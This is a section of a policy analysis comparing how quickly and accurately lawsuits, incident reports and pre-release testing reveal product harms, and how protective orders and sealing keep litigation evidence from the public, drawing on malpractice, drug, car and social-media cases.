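No published study appears to have compared the dates of first lawsuits, first reports and recalls across a representative set of products. The inspector general's random sample of 59 cases comes closest, and it showed how much more manufacturers knew than NHTSA did. But it compared numbers of complaints, not when each side could have recognised a defect, and it included only problems that NHTSA's staff had already identified as possible defects.

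A study that could settle which channel is faster would have to start with a sample of products instead of known scandals. For cars, researchers could draw a random sample of models, including some that were never recalled, and look for defects using insurance claims, repair records and wrecked vehicles. For each defect, they would then find the dates of the first complaint, company report, internal test and lawsuit. If a channel had not revealed a defect after ten years, they would record the lag as "more than ten years", because leaving the defect out would make the channel look faster than it is.

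The date on which each channel held enough evidence to justify an investigation would be a better measure of speed than the date of its first record, because an official can learn very little from a single complaint among 34,000 a year. Researchers could estimate that date by giving analysts one channel's records, a month at a time, and asking when they would act. The analysts should not know which models turned out to be defective. Some of the files should come from safe cars, because otherwise a channel that produced alarms about every model would rank as the fastest.

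The channels also affect each other, which makes it hard to say how one would have performed alone. The KHOU broadcast brought in complaints, the complaints led to an investigation, and a recall usually brings more lawsuits. Researchers could reduce this problem by ignoring anything filed after the first major publicity. They would still need companies' internal records, which few companies would hand over voluntarily. A more modest study could match court filings with NHTSA's early-warning reports for every recall since 2003. It would miss defects that never led to a recall, but it would show how often the first lawsuit came before the first report.

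## Which channel is more accurate: missed harms and false alarms

An early warning can be wrong, and a channel that raises few false alarms may miss most of the harm. Researchers have measured missed harms fairly well in medicine, and an audit of one carmaker gives a rough estimate for cars. They know less about false alarms, although lawsuits have produced several famous ones.

### How much each channel misses

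The best evidence on lawsuits comes from hospitals, because medical records let outsiders judge whether care was negligent even if the patient never complained. In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients who had stayed in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims across the state. Reviewers identified 280 patients whom negligent care had injured, of whom eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the estimated share of such patients who filed was 1.5 percent, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2 percent.

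Comparing the statewide totals makes lawsuits appear to cover a larger share of negligent injuries than they do. There were about 27,000 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries, but most of the claims in the sample did not involve an injury that the reviewers considered negligent.

Doctors' reports of drug reactions miss nearly as much. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not. The figure was still 85 percent in studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an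 earlier review, which had found that underreporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting.

Most of those systems are voluntary, but a legal duty to report, backed by fines, can also miss most cases. Honda had such a duty under the TREAD Act, which Congress passed after the Firestone recall. Honda (2014) acknowledged in a set of questions and answers that between July 2003 and June 2014 it reported 1,144 claims of death or injury to NHTSA and left out 1,729. The company omitted 60 percent of the reportable cases in its files.

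Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) explains how this happened. In 431 cases, staff had left a date field blank or the software could not match Honda's code for the faulty part to one of NHTSA's, so the case was omitted. Honda left out the other 1,298 because it had decided that the rule, which covers a "notice received by a manufacturer", excluded documents its own investigators went out and obtained, such as police accident reports. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda conceded that this reading was wrong.

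A Honda employee noticed a problem in 2011, and NHTSA raised the underreporting with the company in January 2012, but Honda did not start a full audit until September 2014. NHTSA opened a formal investigation the next month, after learning that Honda had failed to report Takata airbag injuries for which people had already made claims against the company (NHTSA, *Honda EWR Reporting*, 2014). Eight of the missing cases involved ruptured Takata airbags (Nawaguna, *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*, 2015).

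The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced $70 million in penalties against Honda, half for failing to report deaths and injuries and half for failing to report warranty claims and similar data. Honda said its review pointed to inadvertent errors. That is plausible for a blank date field, but it does not explain the delay of more than two years. Honda admitted that it had "lacked the urgency needed" during that time. The true share of missed harms was probably above 60 percent, because the audit could count only incidents that Honda had heard about.

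For pre-release tests, the closest equivalent is the number of drugs that turn out to have safety problems after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or named in an FDA safety communication. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. These events were about twice as common among drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated process, and also among those it approved just before its deadline.

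A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covered only cancer drugs with accelerated approval. Of 52 that the FDA approved this way between 2011 and 2020, 36 (69 percent) later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The study also counted ordinary new warnings, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect this pattern if less testing before approval leaves more to discover afterwards.

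These numbers don't support a ranking of the channels, because the hospital and drug-reaction studies count injuries, the Honda audit counts files, and Downing and colleagues count drugs. Their drug figures also leave out every danger that testing caught, including those that led companies to abandon a drug. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so most of the later discoveries changed how doctors used a drug but did not show that the FDA should have rejected it.

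Missing most injuries also matters less if the aim is only to find out that a product is dangerous. Suppose each victim independently has a 1.5 percent chance of suing. A product that injures 1,000 people will lead to about 15 suits, and almost certainly to at least one. A product that injures 20 people has only a 26 percent chance of leading to any. If doctors report 6 percent of injuries, the chance of at least one report about those 20 people is 71 percent, though a single report may not persuade anyone to act.

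### Breast implants, Bendectin and silica

Silicone breast implants led to one of the most expensive false alarms in American litigation. Companies began selling them in 1962, when the FDA could not require approval. In 1984 a San Francisco jury found that implants had caused Maria Stern's autoimmune disease. According to a PBS chronology, her lawyer, Dan Bolton, had found internal documents at the manufacturer, Dow Corning. The documents suggested that the company knew implants often ruptured and leaked, but they did not establish that leaking silicone caused autoimmune disease.

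Bigger verdicts followed, and the FDA restricted the implants in 1992. By March 1994 about 12,000 women had sued, and three companies agreed to a $3.75 billion settlement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$3.75-Billion Settlement OKd in Implant Suits*, women needed proof of an implant and a doctor's confirmation that they had one of the listed conditions, but they did not have to show that the implant had made them ill.

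Three months later, Mayo Clinic researchers published a study that found no increase in connective tissue diseases, such as lupus and scleroderma, among women with implants. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) reviewed 17 studies of the question and found no increased risk. More than 1.5 million American women had implants, so many would have developed these diseases without them. By 1999, the settlement had collapsed under the number of claims, and Dow Corning had filed for bankruptcy.

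The women who sued were right about some things. The Institute of Medicine concluded that ruptures, infections and painful tightening of the scar tissue around the implant were common enough to be the main safety problem. It also found that manufacturers had changed the design many times with little or no testing beforehand. A pre-release rule could have produced some of the missing evidence before the cases reached juries.

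Later research has made the "no link" finding less certain. *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders* describes a study of 24,652 women with silicone implants, who were 45 percent more likely than similar women without them to have a diagnosis of an autoimmune or rheumatic disorder. The difference might arise because women with implants see doctors more often. Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla (2024) still call the link contentious in *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation*. Even if implants caused the whole difference, they would account for only 31 percent of the cases among women who had them.

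Individual case reports did reveal one serious illness that studies of common diseases had not. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma that grows in the surrounding scar tissue. Doctors had noticed the cancer in a small number of patients because it hardly ever appears in the breast otherwise, which makes it close to a signature harm.

Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, is a clearer false alarm. Millions of women took it, and about 3 in 100 babies have a birth defect whether or not their mothers take anything, so many users were bound to have affected children. Families filed roughly 2,000 suits. The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, stopped selling the drug in 1983. More than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients found no link to birth defects. American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved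 the same combination of ingredients again.

Lawsuits can raise false alarms even about signature harms, which should be harder to get wrong. Only silica dust causes the lung disease silicosis, for example, so a correct diagnosis nearly settles the question of cause. In 2005 Janis Graham Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined the evidence in about 10,000 silicosis claims. Twelve doctors had diagnosed more than 9,000 of the claimants, often after mass screenings that law firms had arranged. More than half of the claimants had earlier claimed to have asbestosis, although people very rarely have both diseases. Jack rejected the diagnoses as unreliable and wrote that they "were manufactured for money". Defence lawyers had exposed the problem largely by questioning the doctors under oath, so discovery helped to correct a false alarm that litigation had created.

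### How often ordinary claims are wrong

Famous false alarms, like famous scandals, are a poor guide to how often such things happen. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Doctors read each file and judged whether the patient was injured and whether a medical error had caused the injury.

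They found no error in 37 percent of the claims, and insurers or courts had paid 28 percent of those. In another 3 percent they found no injury. Claimants whose injuries resulted from error went unpaid 27 percent of the time. Because most claims involved error, failing to pay a valid claim was a more common mistake than paying an invalid one.

In the same sample, about 62 percent of all claims involved an injury from error. The share was 81 percent among paid claims and 37 percent among unpaid ones. An outsider can therefore treat payment as fairly good evidence of a harmful error, but nonpayment is only weak evidence against one. The judgments about error are imprecise because the doctors who made them knew how each case had ended and sometimes disagreed, especially about missed or delayed diagnoses.

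These rates probably should not be applied to suits over drugs or AI models. A mistake about whether one surgeon erred affects one case, but if lawyers are wrong about whether a drug can cause birth defects, every suit over the drug is wrong for the same reason. Lawsuits as a whole could therefore have a modest error rate even if nearly all the suits over a particular product are mistaken.

Other channels raise false alarms too, such as drivers' complaints that their Audis accelerated on their own. In the 1970s, laboratory rats that ate large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours, and Congress required a warning label on products that contained it. Congress dropped the requirement in 2000, after researchers concluded that the tumours arose through a mechanism that did not apply to people.

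### How courts screen expert evidence

Lawsuits over Bendectin also led to the test that federal courts use to screen experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, two boys with limb defects relied on experts who cited animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of published human data. The Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that the judge must decide whether an expert's method is scientifically sound and fits the facts of the case before letting a jury hear the expert. Judges consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether other scientists accept it.

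The boys lost when the case returned to the appeals court in 1995. That court wanted evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of limb defects. If a product multiplies a risk by *R*, the share of ill users who owe their illness to it is

*(R − 1) / R*

When *R* is 2, the share is half, so the product is "more likely than not" the cause of a typical user's illness only when *R* is above 2. Some courts accept a lower *R* if the plaintiff can rule out other likely causes.

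Screening scientific evidence helped end the implant litigation. In 1996 a federal judge in Oregon took advice from independent scientists and excluded the plaintiffs' evidence that implants caused disease. Sam Pointer, the judge in charge of the federal implant cases, appointed a separate panel of scientists, which reached a similar conclusion after two years. The panel cost about $800,000, a tiny fraction of the 1994 settlement.

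But the same screen blocks true claims when nobody has done the research. The residents who sued DuPont over C8 had none at first, and a strict judge could have dismissed their case before a health study supported part of it.

Courts and regulators can treat similar evidence differently, as they did with Parlodel, a drug that some women took after childbirth to stop producing milk. Some of these women had strokes. In 1994, the FDA moved to end this use of the drug because the possible danger outweighed a small benefit. No human study had settled whether Parlodel caused strokes, and in 2001 and 2002 two federal appeals courts upheld decisions to exclude experts who said it did, because the experts relied mainly on case reports, animal studies and comparisons with similar drugs.

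Both approaches suit their purposes, since a regulator can act on a suspicion while a court has to decide whether one party must pay another. But dismissals are hard to interpret as evidence about a product. The Bendectin plaintiffs lost against a large body of evidence that the drug was safe, while the Parlodel plaintiffs lost because there was so little evidence either way.

### The same thousand injuries, counted two ways

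Suppose a million people use a product for a year and it makes 1,000 of them seriously ill. If the illness is a signature harm, perhaps one of the million would have had it anyway. If it is common, perhaps 20,000 would have, and the product raises the total to 21,000. Assume that 1.5 percent of the people who fall ill sue and that doctors report 6 percent of cases.

| | Signature harm (1,001 cases instead of 1) | Common illness (21,000 cases instead of 20,000) |
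|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | About 15, nearly all justified | About 315, of which 15 are justified |
| Incident reports | About 60, of an illness doctors hardly ever see | About 1,260, compared with 1,200 if the product were harmless |
| Controlled study of 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users | About 10 cases against none | About 210 cases against 200, a gap that chance could easily explain |
| Records of a million users and a million similar non-users | 1,001 cases against 1 | 21,000 cases against 20,000, too large a gap for chance |

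Any of the channels would reveal the signature harm. Fifteen suits over a nearly unknown disease would alarm a regulator, even though 98 percent of the victims never sued.

With the common illness, the chance that the product made a given plaintiff ill is about 1 in 21. A court that requires proof that the product doubled the risk would dismiss all 315 suits, including the 15 justified ones. A settlement on the terms of the 1994 implant deal would pay all 315 people, 300 of whom would have fallen ill anyway. The figure of 315 suits is a generous estimate, because few people with a common illness would think to blame the product unless a news story or an advertisement suggested it.

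Reports would not help much either. If doctors reported 6.3 percent of cases instead of 6 percent, a harmless product would also lead to 1,260 reports. A single television broadcast could change the reporting rate by far more than 0.3 percentage points.

By conventional statistical standards, a controlled study would need about 315,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in the common illness. Existing medical records might cover that many people, but those who chose the product might have been 5 percent more likely to fall ill anyway. Assigning people to the groups at random avoids this problem, but drug companies can rarely afford a randomised trial of that size. A chatbot developer with hundreds of millions of users could compare two versions of its model on that scale quite cheaply, although it would still need a way to learn what happened to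 people after they logged off.

### Selective signals and single cases

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers lawsuits too unrepresentative to guide AI policy. Its paper *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* describes regulation by litigation as "selection bias producing fragmentary, delayed signals". Arbitration clauses keep many consumer disputes out of court, and class-action rules make it hard to combine small losses. The remaining suits can take years, and confidentiality agreements hide much of what they uncover. A developer trying to learn from the results would see an unrepresentative selection of harms from products it had already replaced.

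The malpractice studies support much of this. Only a tiny share of negligently injured patients filed claims, and the claims that Studdert and colleagues examined closed an average of five years after the injury. R Street's complaint about frivolous suits has less support, since claims without an error accounted for at most 16 percent of the total cost in that sample. The alternatives R Street prefers, including industry-led standards and incident reporting without heavy mandates, are also subject to selection bias. Doctors did not report most drug reactions under largely voluntary systems, and Honda left out most of its cases even though the law required it to report them.

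Selection bias matters less when one case can answer the question. A biased sample of crashes cannot show how often ignition switches fail, but the wreck of Brooke Melton's Cobalt showed that the switch could fail and why. Perfect crash statistics might have shown that Cobalt airbags failed unusually often, but they could not have shown that GM had changed a part without changing its number. Similarly, a health study could not have shown what DuPont knew about C8.

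Some claims also turn out to be unfounded because people may have to sue to learn what happened. Studdert and colleagues observe that, before filing, patients and their lawyers often have trouble finding this out, and that litigation brings out the information. If people could sue only when they already had proof, there would be fewer false alarms, but companies could keep more information secret.

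Still, the Stern verdict shows how a jury can infer too much from a single case. The documents were good evidence of what Dow Corning knew about leaks, but they could not show what caused Stern's disease. Similarly, a chatbot transcript can show exactly how the model answered a suicidal user, but estimating how many deaths chatbots cause would also require knowing how many such users would have died even if they hadn't used one.

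## Whether the findings become public

A lawsuit can uncover the truth about a product without the public learning it. In December 2011 a Georgia court approved a protective order that Brooke Melton's family and GM had agreed on. The order barred the family from sharing what Lance Cooper had found in GM's files, although other people were still driving the same cars. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kevin Vincent, NHTSA's former chief lawyer, blamed the order for holding back the agency, which he said could have acted sooner.

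The order probably mattered less than Vincent suggests, since NHTSA had already overlooked a correct explanation of the defect in 2007. Still, GM didn't decide to recall the cars until nine months after Cooper questioned its engineer, a long delay for such a dangerous defect.

### How evidence stays hidden

Companies can keep evidence private at almost every stage of a dispute. Many consumer contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts do, and outsiders can't attend the hearings or read the case file. California requires arbitration firms to publish basic facts about consumer cases, such as the company's name and the outcome, but not the evidence.

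If the case goes to court, the company often offers to hand over documents quickly in return for a protective order. A plaintiff's lawyer who refuses may have to fight for each document, so most have good reason to accept. Under a "blanket" order, the company decides which documents to mark confidential, and a judge reviews the marking only if someone objects. The plaintiff's lawyer can't show the confidential documents to a regulator, a journalist or another lawyer with a similar case. Because of this restriction, each lawyer in the early suits against cigarette companies had to repeat work others had already done.

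Once a lawyer attaches a document to a motion, it stays secret only if a judge seals it. Most federal appeals courts require a compelling reason to seal a document, a stricter test than the "good cause" needed for a protective order. If the parties settle before trial, the seal usually stays in place, and the agreement may also require the plaintiff to keep quiet.

Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) describes a case that went through all of these stages except arbitration. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma in 2001 for misleading doctors about OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that the company marketed as relieving pain for 12 hours. Purdue handed over its marketing records under a protective order. In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the evidence could persuade a jury, but he sealed it because both sides asked him to. Purdue then settled for $10 million.

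The records stayed secret until the Los Angeles Times published leaked copies in 2016. They showed that the drug often wore off early, and that when doctors raised concerns, sales staff advised bigger doses. About 245,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in those 12 years. That count includes people who did not take OxyContin, so nobody can say how many of them an earlier release would have saved. Purdue says it gave the FDA all the information the agency required. But in 2010 a federal judge refused to let a Mississippi lawyer send the FDA 21 of the company's documents.

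### How often judges agree to secrecy

Reuters used machine learning to search the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016 to find out whether such cases were typical. Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* that judges had allowed sealing in at least 65 percent of the product liability cases.

That figure covers anything sealed, including medical records that ought to be private. The reporters therefore read the dockets of the 115 largest groups of product suits that federal courts had combined over the previous 20 years, which held nearly 250,000 individual claims. They found that judges had sealed information relevant to health and safety in 55 of the groups, and had given no explanation in 85 percent of those, according to Claims Journal (2019). In at least 31 of the 115, judges had sealed whole arguments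 about the strength of the evidence.

The reporters couldn't read the sealed documents, so they inferred their contents from unredacted passages and other public filings. They may have missed some important evidence and overrated some trivial evidence. Levine and Girion also say that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges sealed evidence in a handful of cases. That figure doesn't show how many of those people a warning would have protected.

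*Secrecy by Stipulation* covers protective orders, the earlier step. Engstrom and colleagues analysed more than 2.2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2012. Both sides jointly made about 45 percent of the requests for these orders. Judges refused only 4.1 percent of the joint requests, in whole or in part. Of the 727 judges who ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 never refused one.

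The researchers read 300 of the approved orders to check whether lawyers were asking only when they had a good reason, which could explain the high approval rate. Only 32 percent of the orders mentioned good cause, and 17 percent gave a reason specific to the case. In at least 78 percent, the judge had signed the lawyers' draft without changing its substance or even its grammar. Judges may have discussed some orders informally, and two of the regional appeals courts do not require them to find good cause when both sides agree. But in the three regions that clearly do require it, even fewer orders mentioned good cause.

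*Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (Endo, 2020) uses old data, a set of 100 joint proposals from January 2018. Judges had rejected five of them, so practice had probably changed little by 2018.

Many of the same researchers later studied sealing, where judges should be much stricter. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, found that judges granted about 90 percent of requests to seal in cases filed from 2005 to 2011. The other side had opposed only about one request in 14. Of the more than 600 orders the team read, half cited no legal standard and just 3 percent contained a specific finding of fact.

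About 3 percent of all civil cases in that study had a sealed document, far below Reuters's 65 percent for product cases. Many civil cases end before anyone files much evidence. Courts also combine thousands of product suits under one judge, so a single sealing order can cover them all.

The sealing study opens with a case in which secrecy may have contributed to a child's death. In 1988 a Remington Model 700 rifle went off in a Montana boy's hands and shot his brother in both legs. The family sued, and a federal court sealed evidence that Remington had known about the defect. The Barber family had never heard of that case when, twelve years later and 85 miles away, Barb Barber released the safety on the same model to unload it. The rifle fired and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus.

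People outside a lawsuit can ask the court to lift secrecy. The Incidental Economist's *Confidentiality in Drug and Medical Device Litigation* recounts how, in 2009, the journal *PLOS Medicine* and the New York Times helped to overturn a protective order covering documents about hormone therapy. The documents showed how the drug company Wyeth had distorted the medical literature. Such challenges are rare, because outsiders must pay for them and seldom know what they are looking for. Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026) reports that a Stanford centre is hiring a lawyer to oppose sealing on the public's behalf. Stanford researchers also want courts to award legal fees to outsiders who succeed.

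### Trials and the price of silence

Secrecy before trial matters more when few cases go to trial. Chamblee Burch and Lahav (2021), in *Information for the Common Good in Mass Torts*, argue that judges should pay more attention to openness when trials are rare. In the year to September 2019, federal courts closed 311,520 civil cases and held only 2,228 trials, or 0.7 percent, according to the Jotwell review of the article.

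Chamblee Burch and Lahav call the information from a lawsuit a "common good" because society can use it, but also because the parties can sell it. A company may pay extra for silence, an amount the two scholars call a secrecy premium. Suppose an injured person would settle for $2 million, and publishing the company's documents would cost it another $50 million in lost sales and new suits. The company would be willing to pay $5 million for a settlement that included silence, and the injured person would have good reason to accept. The future customers whom the documents might have warned have no say in the settlement.

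Some plaintiffs refuse to settle if it means keeping the evidence secret. Families of nine people killed in the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting settled with Remington's insurers in 2022 for $73 million and the right to release thousands of pages of company documents. Their lawyer said they could have settled sooner if they had given up the documents. Few injured people can wait that long, and the chatbot company Character.AI settled several families' suits before any reached a jury.

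Chamblee Burch and Lahav want judges to tailor confidentiality to the public interest in each case, rather than publish everything. A judge could protect a formula but release test results, or let lawyers in similar cases share documents, as a Virginia statute already does for injury suits. Judges do sometimes release sensitive material. In 2026 a court unsealed chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada.

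A judge can also let a safety agency see documents that remain closed to the public. NHTSA published guidance on such exceptions in 2016. In 2017 it opened an investigation into Goodyear tyres on motor homes, partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records. Giving agencies this access seems the easiest reform to defend, since it does little harm to privacy or trade secrets.

### What regulators cannot say

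Regulators also withhold information. California will release only anonymised summaries of the incidents reported under SB 53. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees most household products, faces an older and more detailed restriction on disclosure, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act.

Before the commission releases information that would identify a manufacturer, it generally has to notify the company, give it 15 days to comment and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. A company that still objects can sue to block the release. The rules are tighter for hazard reports that companies must file. The commission generally can't release those unless the company agrees to disclosure or to a remedy, or the commission files a formal complaint or finds that public safety requires disclosure.

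One example is the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies that Fisher-Price began selling in 2009. On 5 April 2019 the company and the commission warned parents to stop using it once a baby could roll over, and mentioned ten deaths since 2015. Three days later, the magazine Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. It could make this link partly because the commission had mistakenly sent it data that included product names. On 12 April Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers. By January 2023 the commission knew of about 100 deaths, including at least eight after the recall.

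A reasonable argument for section 6(b) is that some babies will die in any popular sleeper, however safe, because about 3,500 American babies die suddenly in their sleep each year. But outside doctors and engineers can't check the cause of a death if they don't know which product was involved. The commission later paid for a study of how babies move and breathe in inclined sleepers, and the researchers concluded that none of the sleepers they tested was safe for sleep. Someone could have done that research years earlier if the reports had been public.

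### The social media addiction trials

The suits over social media addiction are the best recent test of how much a large technology case can make public. They followed a leak in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and officials internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Families started suing in early 2022, and hundreds more followed, along with school districts and states. The plaintiffs argued that features such as endless scrolling were defective designs, partly because US law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post.

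The first case to reach a jury was brought by a 20-year-old Californian, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. Her trial came about two and a half years after she sued in 2023, and four years after the first family sued. Snap settled with her about a week before jury selection in January 2026, and TikTok settled just as it was about to begin. Neither disclosed the terms. Only Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube defended themselves in open court.

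Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified, and jurors saw documents that the company would not have chosen to publish. One contained an estimate that about 4 million children under 13 had been using Instagram in 2015, despite its minimum age of 13. According to another, the company had to attract teenagers as "tweens" to win them over. The jury also heard that Zuckerberg had allowed filters imitating cosmetic surgery after outside experts warned that the filters could harm girls.

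Court filings had revealed some of the most important evidence before the trial. In November 2025 a filing in the related federal litigation described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta had ended the project and said the study's method was flawed. TikTok's internal research became public by accident in 2024, when journalists found they could read the blacked-out parts of Kentucky's complaint by copying the text. A judge then sealed the complaint.

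In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal. The documents are more useful than the verdict for estimating how many teenagers the products harm, because researchers now know which internal studies to ask for.

Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026. It agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety settlement*, 2026). Deese (*Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, 2026) gives the same sum but fewer states. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026).

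The settlement may protect more children than K.G.M.'s verdict, but it means no jury will decide the states' claims. States can insist on disclosure more easily than most families because they can wait longer. In 1998 they made cigarette companies put millions of pages of litigation documents online, and researchers still use them.

### The case for confidentiality

Reformers mostly ask judges to examine secrecy more closely when a document concerns public safety, and hardly anyone wants to abolish protective orders. Lawsuits bring out medical histories, trade secrets and private details about people who never chose to be involved. In a chatbot case, the files may also include other users' intimate conversations, or prompts that reliably produce instructions for a weapon.

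Defenders of current practice also argue that secrecy makes more evidence available to the parties. A company that expects its emails to become public will resist every discovery request, and the judge may then allow less. Injured people may decide not to sue if they would lose their privacy. Without confidentiality, cases might take longer to settle, and companies might move more disputes to arbitration.

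Engstrom and colleagues doubt that judges would have to cut back discovery, because a document too sensitive to hand over openly would meet the good-cause test anyway. Abner Mikva, a former federal judge, thought companies unable to count on secrecy might offer generous settlements before discovery began. Plaintiffs would benefit, but the public would learn less because the companies would never have to hand over their files.

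Researchers could test both sides' predictions. Federal courts assign many cases to judges at random, and some judges examine joint requests far more closely than others, so researchers could compare similar product cases before strict and lenient judges. They would need to measure how long the company took to produce its main documents, how often the parties fought over them, when the case settled and for how much, and whether safety information reached a regulator.

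The protective-order data contain roughly 2,900 refusals, which might be enough for a first test. Of the cases where a judge fully refused a joint request, 40 percent never had a later order, so many parties managed without one. But Engstrom and colleagues did not measure how much evidence those parties exchanged, and some may have signed private agreements instead. Three judges in one California district accounted for 23 percent of the refusals in the sample, so a comparison might reflect their other habits. Texas could provide another test, because since 1990 its courts have had to weigh public health and safety before sealing records. Researchers could compare product suits there before and after the change with suits in neighbouring states. They would also need to count the Texas suits that companies moved to federal court to avoid the rule.

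## Whether the threat of lawsuits helps or hinders reporting and testing

A company that fears a lawsuit can keep its documents secret or avoid creating them. Critics of liability say that fear of being sued makes companies cancel studies and staff hide mistakes. Defenders say that managers learn from lawsuits about problems that nobody inside the organisation had passed on. Both effects can occur in the same organisation, and some of the best evidence on them comes from hospitals.

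### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps people quiet

Patient-safety experts have long believed that malpractice suits encourage doctors and nurses to hide mistakes. Hyman and Silver (2005) call this the conventional wisdom and dispute it in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* Hospitals did use to discourage openness. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) interviewed hospital risk managers, who handle insurance and legal claims. One recalled that until about 2001, lawyers for the University of Michigan's hospitals told staff to "shut up" whenever something went wrong.

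Research that Schwartz reviews suggests that fear of lawsuits isn't the main reason doctors fail to report errors, because doctors with less to fear don't report more. Doctors in specialties that patients rarely sue report no more than others. Doctors in New Zealand, which compensates injured patients without asking who was at fault, underreport almost as much as American doctors. A 2003 survey of US states found little difference between reporting systems that promised confidentiality and those that didn't. Doctors and nurses also blame underreporting on lack of time, fear of punishment and doubts that reports do any good.

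Liability may matter more when a company decides whether to pay for a study. Cahoy (2007) argues in *Medical Product Information Incentives and the Transparency Paradox* that forcing drug companies to publish more of their results could leave the public with less information. Companies run some trials voluntarily, and if they have to publish bad results that patients can use to sue, the cheapest response may be to run fewer trials.

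Merck's experience with Vioxx shows how much a company can lose when a test reveals harm. Merck confirmed the drug's heart risk while testing a new use for it, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims. Wagner's account of deliberate ignorance rests on similar reasoning, and Cahoy adds that a duty to disclose can make companies even less willing to test. Nobody can count the trials that companies decided not to run, so the size of this effect is unknown.

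### What hospitals and police departments learn from being sued

Schwartz also tested the defenders' claim by asking hospital staff what lawsuits had taught them. After 25 interviews, Schwartz sent a survey to more than 5,000 members of a national association of risk managers, then interviewed ten of the 413 (about 8 percent) who replied. People who see no value in lawsuits may have been less likely to reply.

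About 58 percent of respondents said that more than a tenth of claims and lawsuits concerned alleged negligence they hadn't known about. At the smallest hospitals the figure was 35 percent, perhaps because a risk manager there hears about most accidents anyway.

The new allegations most often concerned diagnosis and treatment. Suppose a doctor reads an X-ray as normal, and three years later the patient turns out to have lung cancer. Nobody files an incident report at the time because nobody knows about the mistake, and by the time someone does, the patient may be seeing doctors elsewhere. Schwartz cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which diagnosis and treatment errors appeared in almost 25 percent of malpractice claims but only 1.1 percent of incident reports. Lawsuits are slow, but a system that records accidents as they happen may be useless for harms that take years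 to appear.

Hospitals also learned more from lawsuits about accidents they had already investigated. In one case, a maternity patient died of a haemorrhage, and the doctor's colleagues decided that the death was unfortunate but not caused by negligence. After a lawsuit began, the hospital's insurer consulted three or four outside experts, and all of them criticised the care. The insurer's vice president of claims took the findings to the chief medical officer and pressed for changes in obstetric care, pointing out that the insurer had not found even one supportive expert.

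Old claims can also be useful when many are studied together. In 1983 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting closed malpractice files from around the country. The first 900 included 14 sudden cardiac arrests, which were so rare that doctors had not recognised them as a problem. About ten years later, the rate of anaesthesia errors had fallen from at least 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000. Many experts attribute most of the drop to the study, although better monitoring equipment also spread during those years.

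Hospital staff still rated internal reports and patients' complaints as more useful than lawsuits. They used lawsuits to find out what the other sources had missed.

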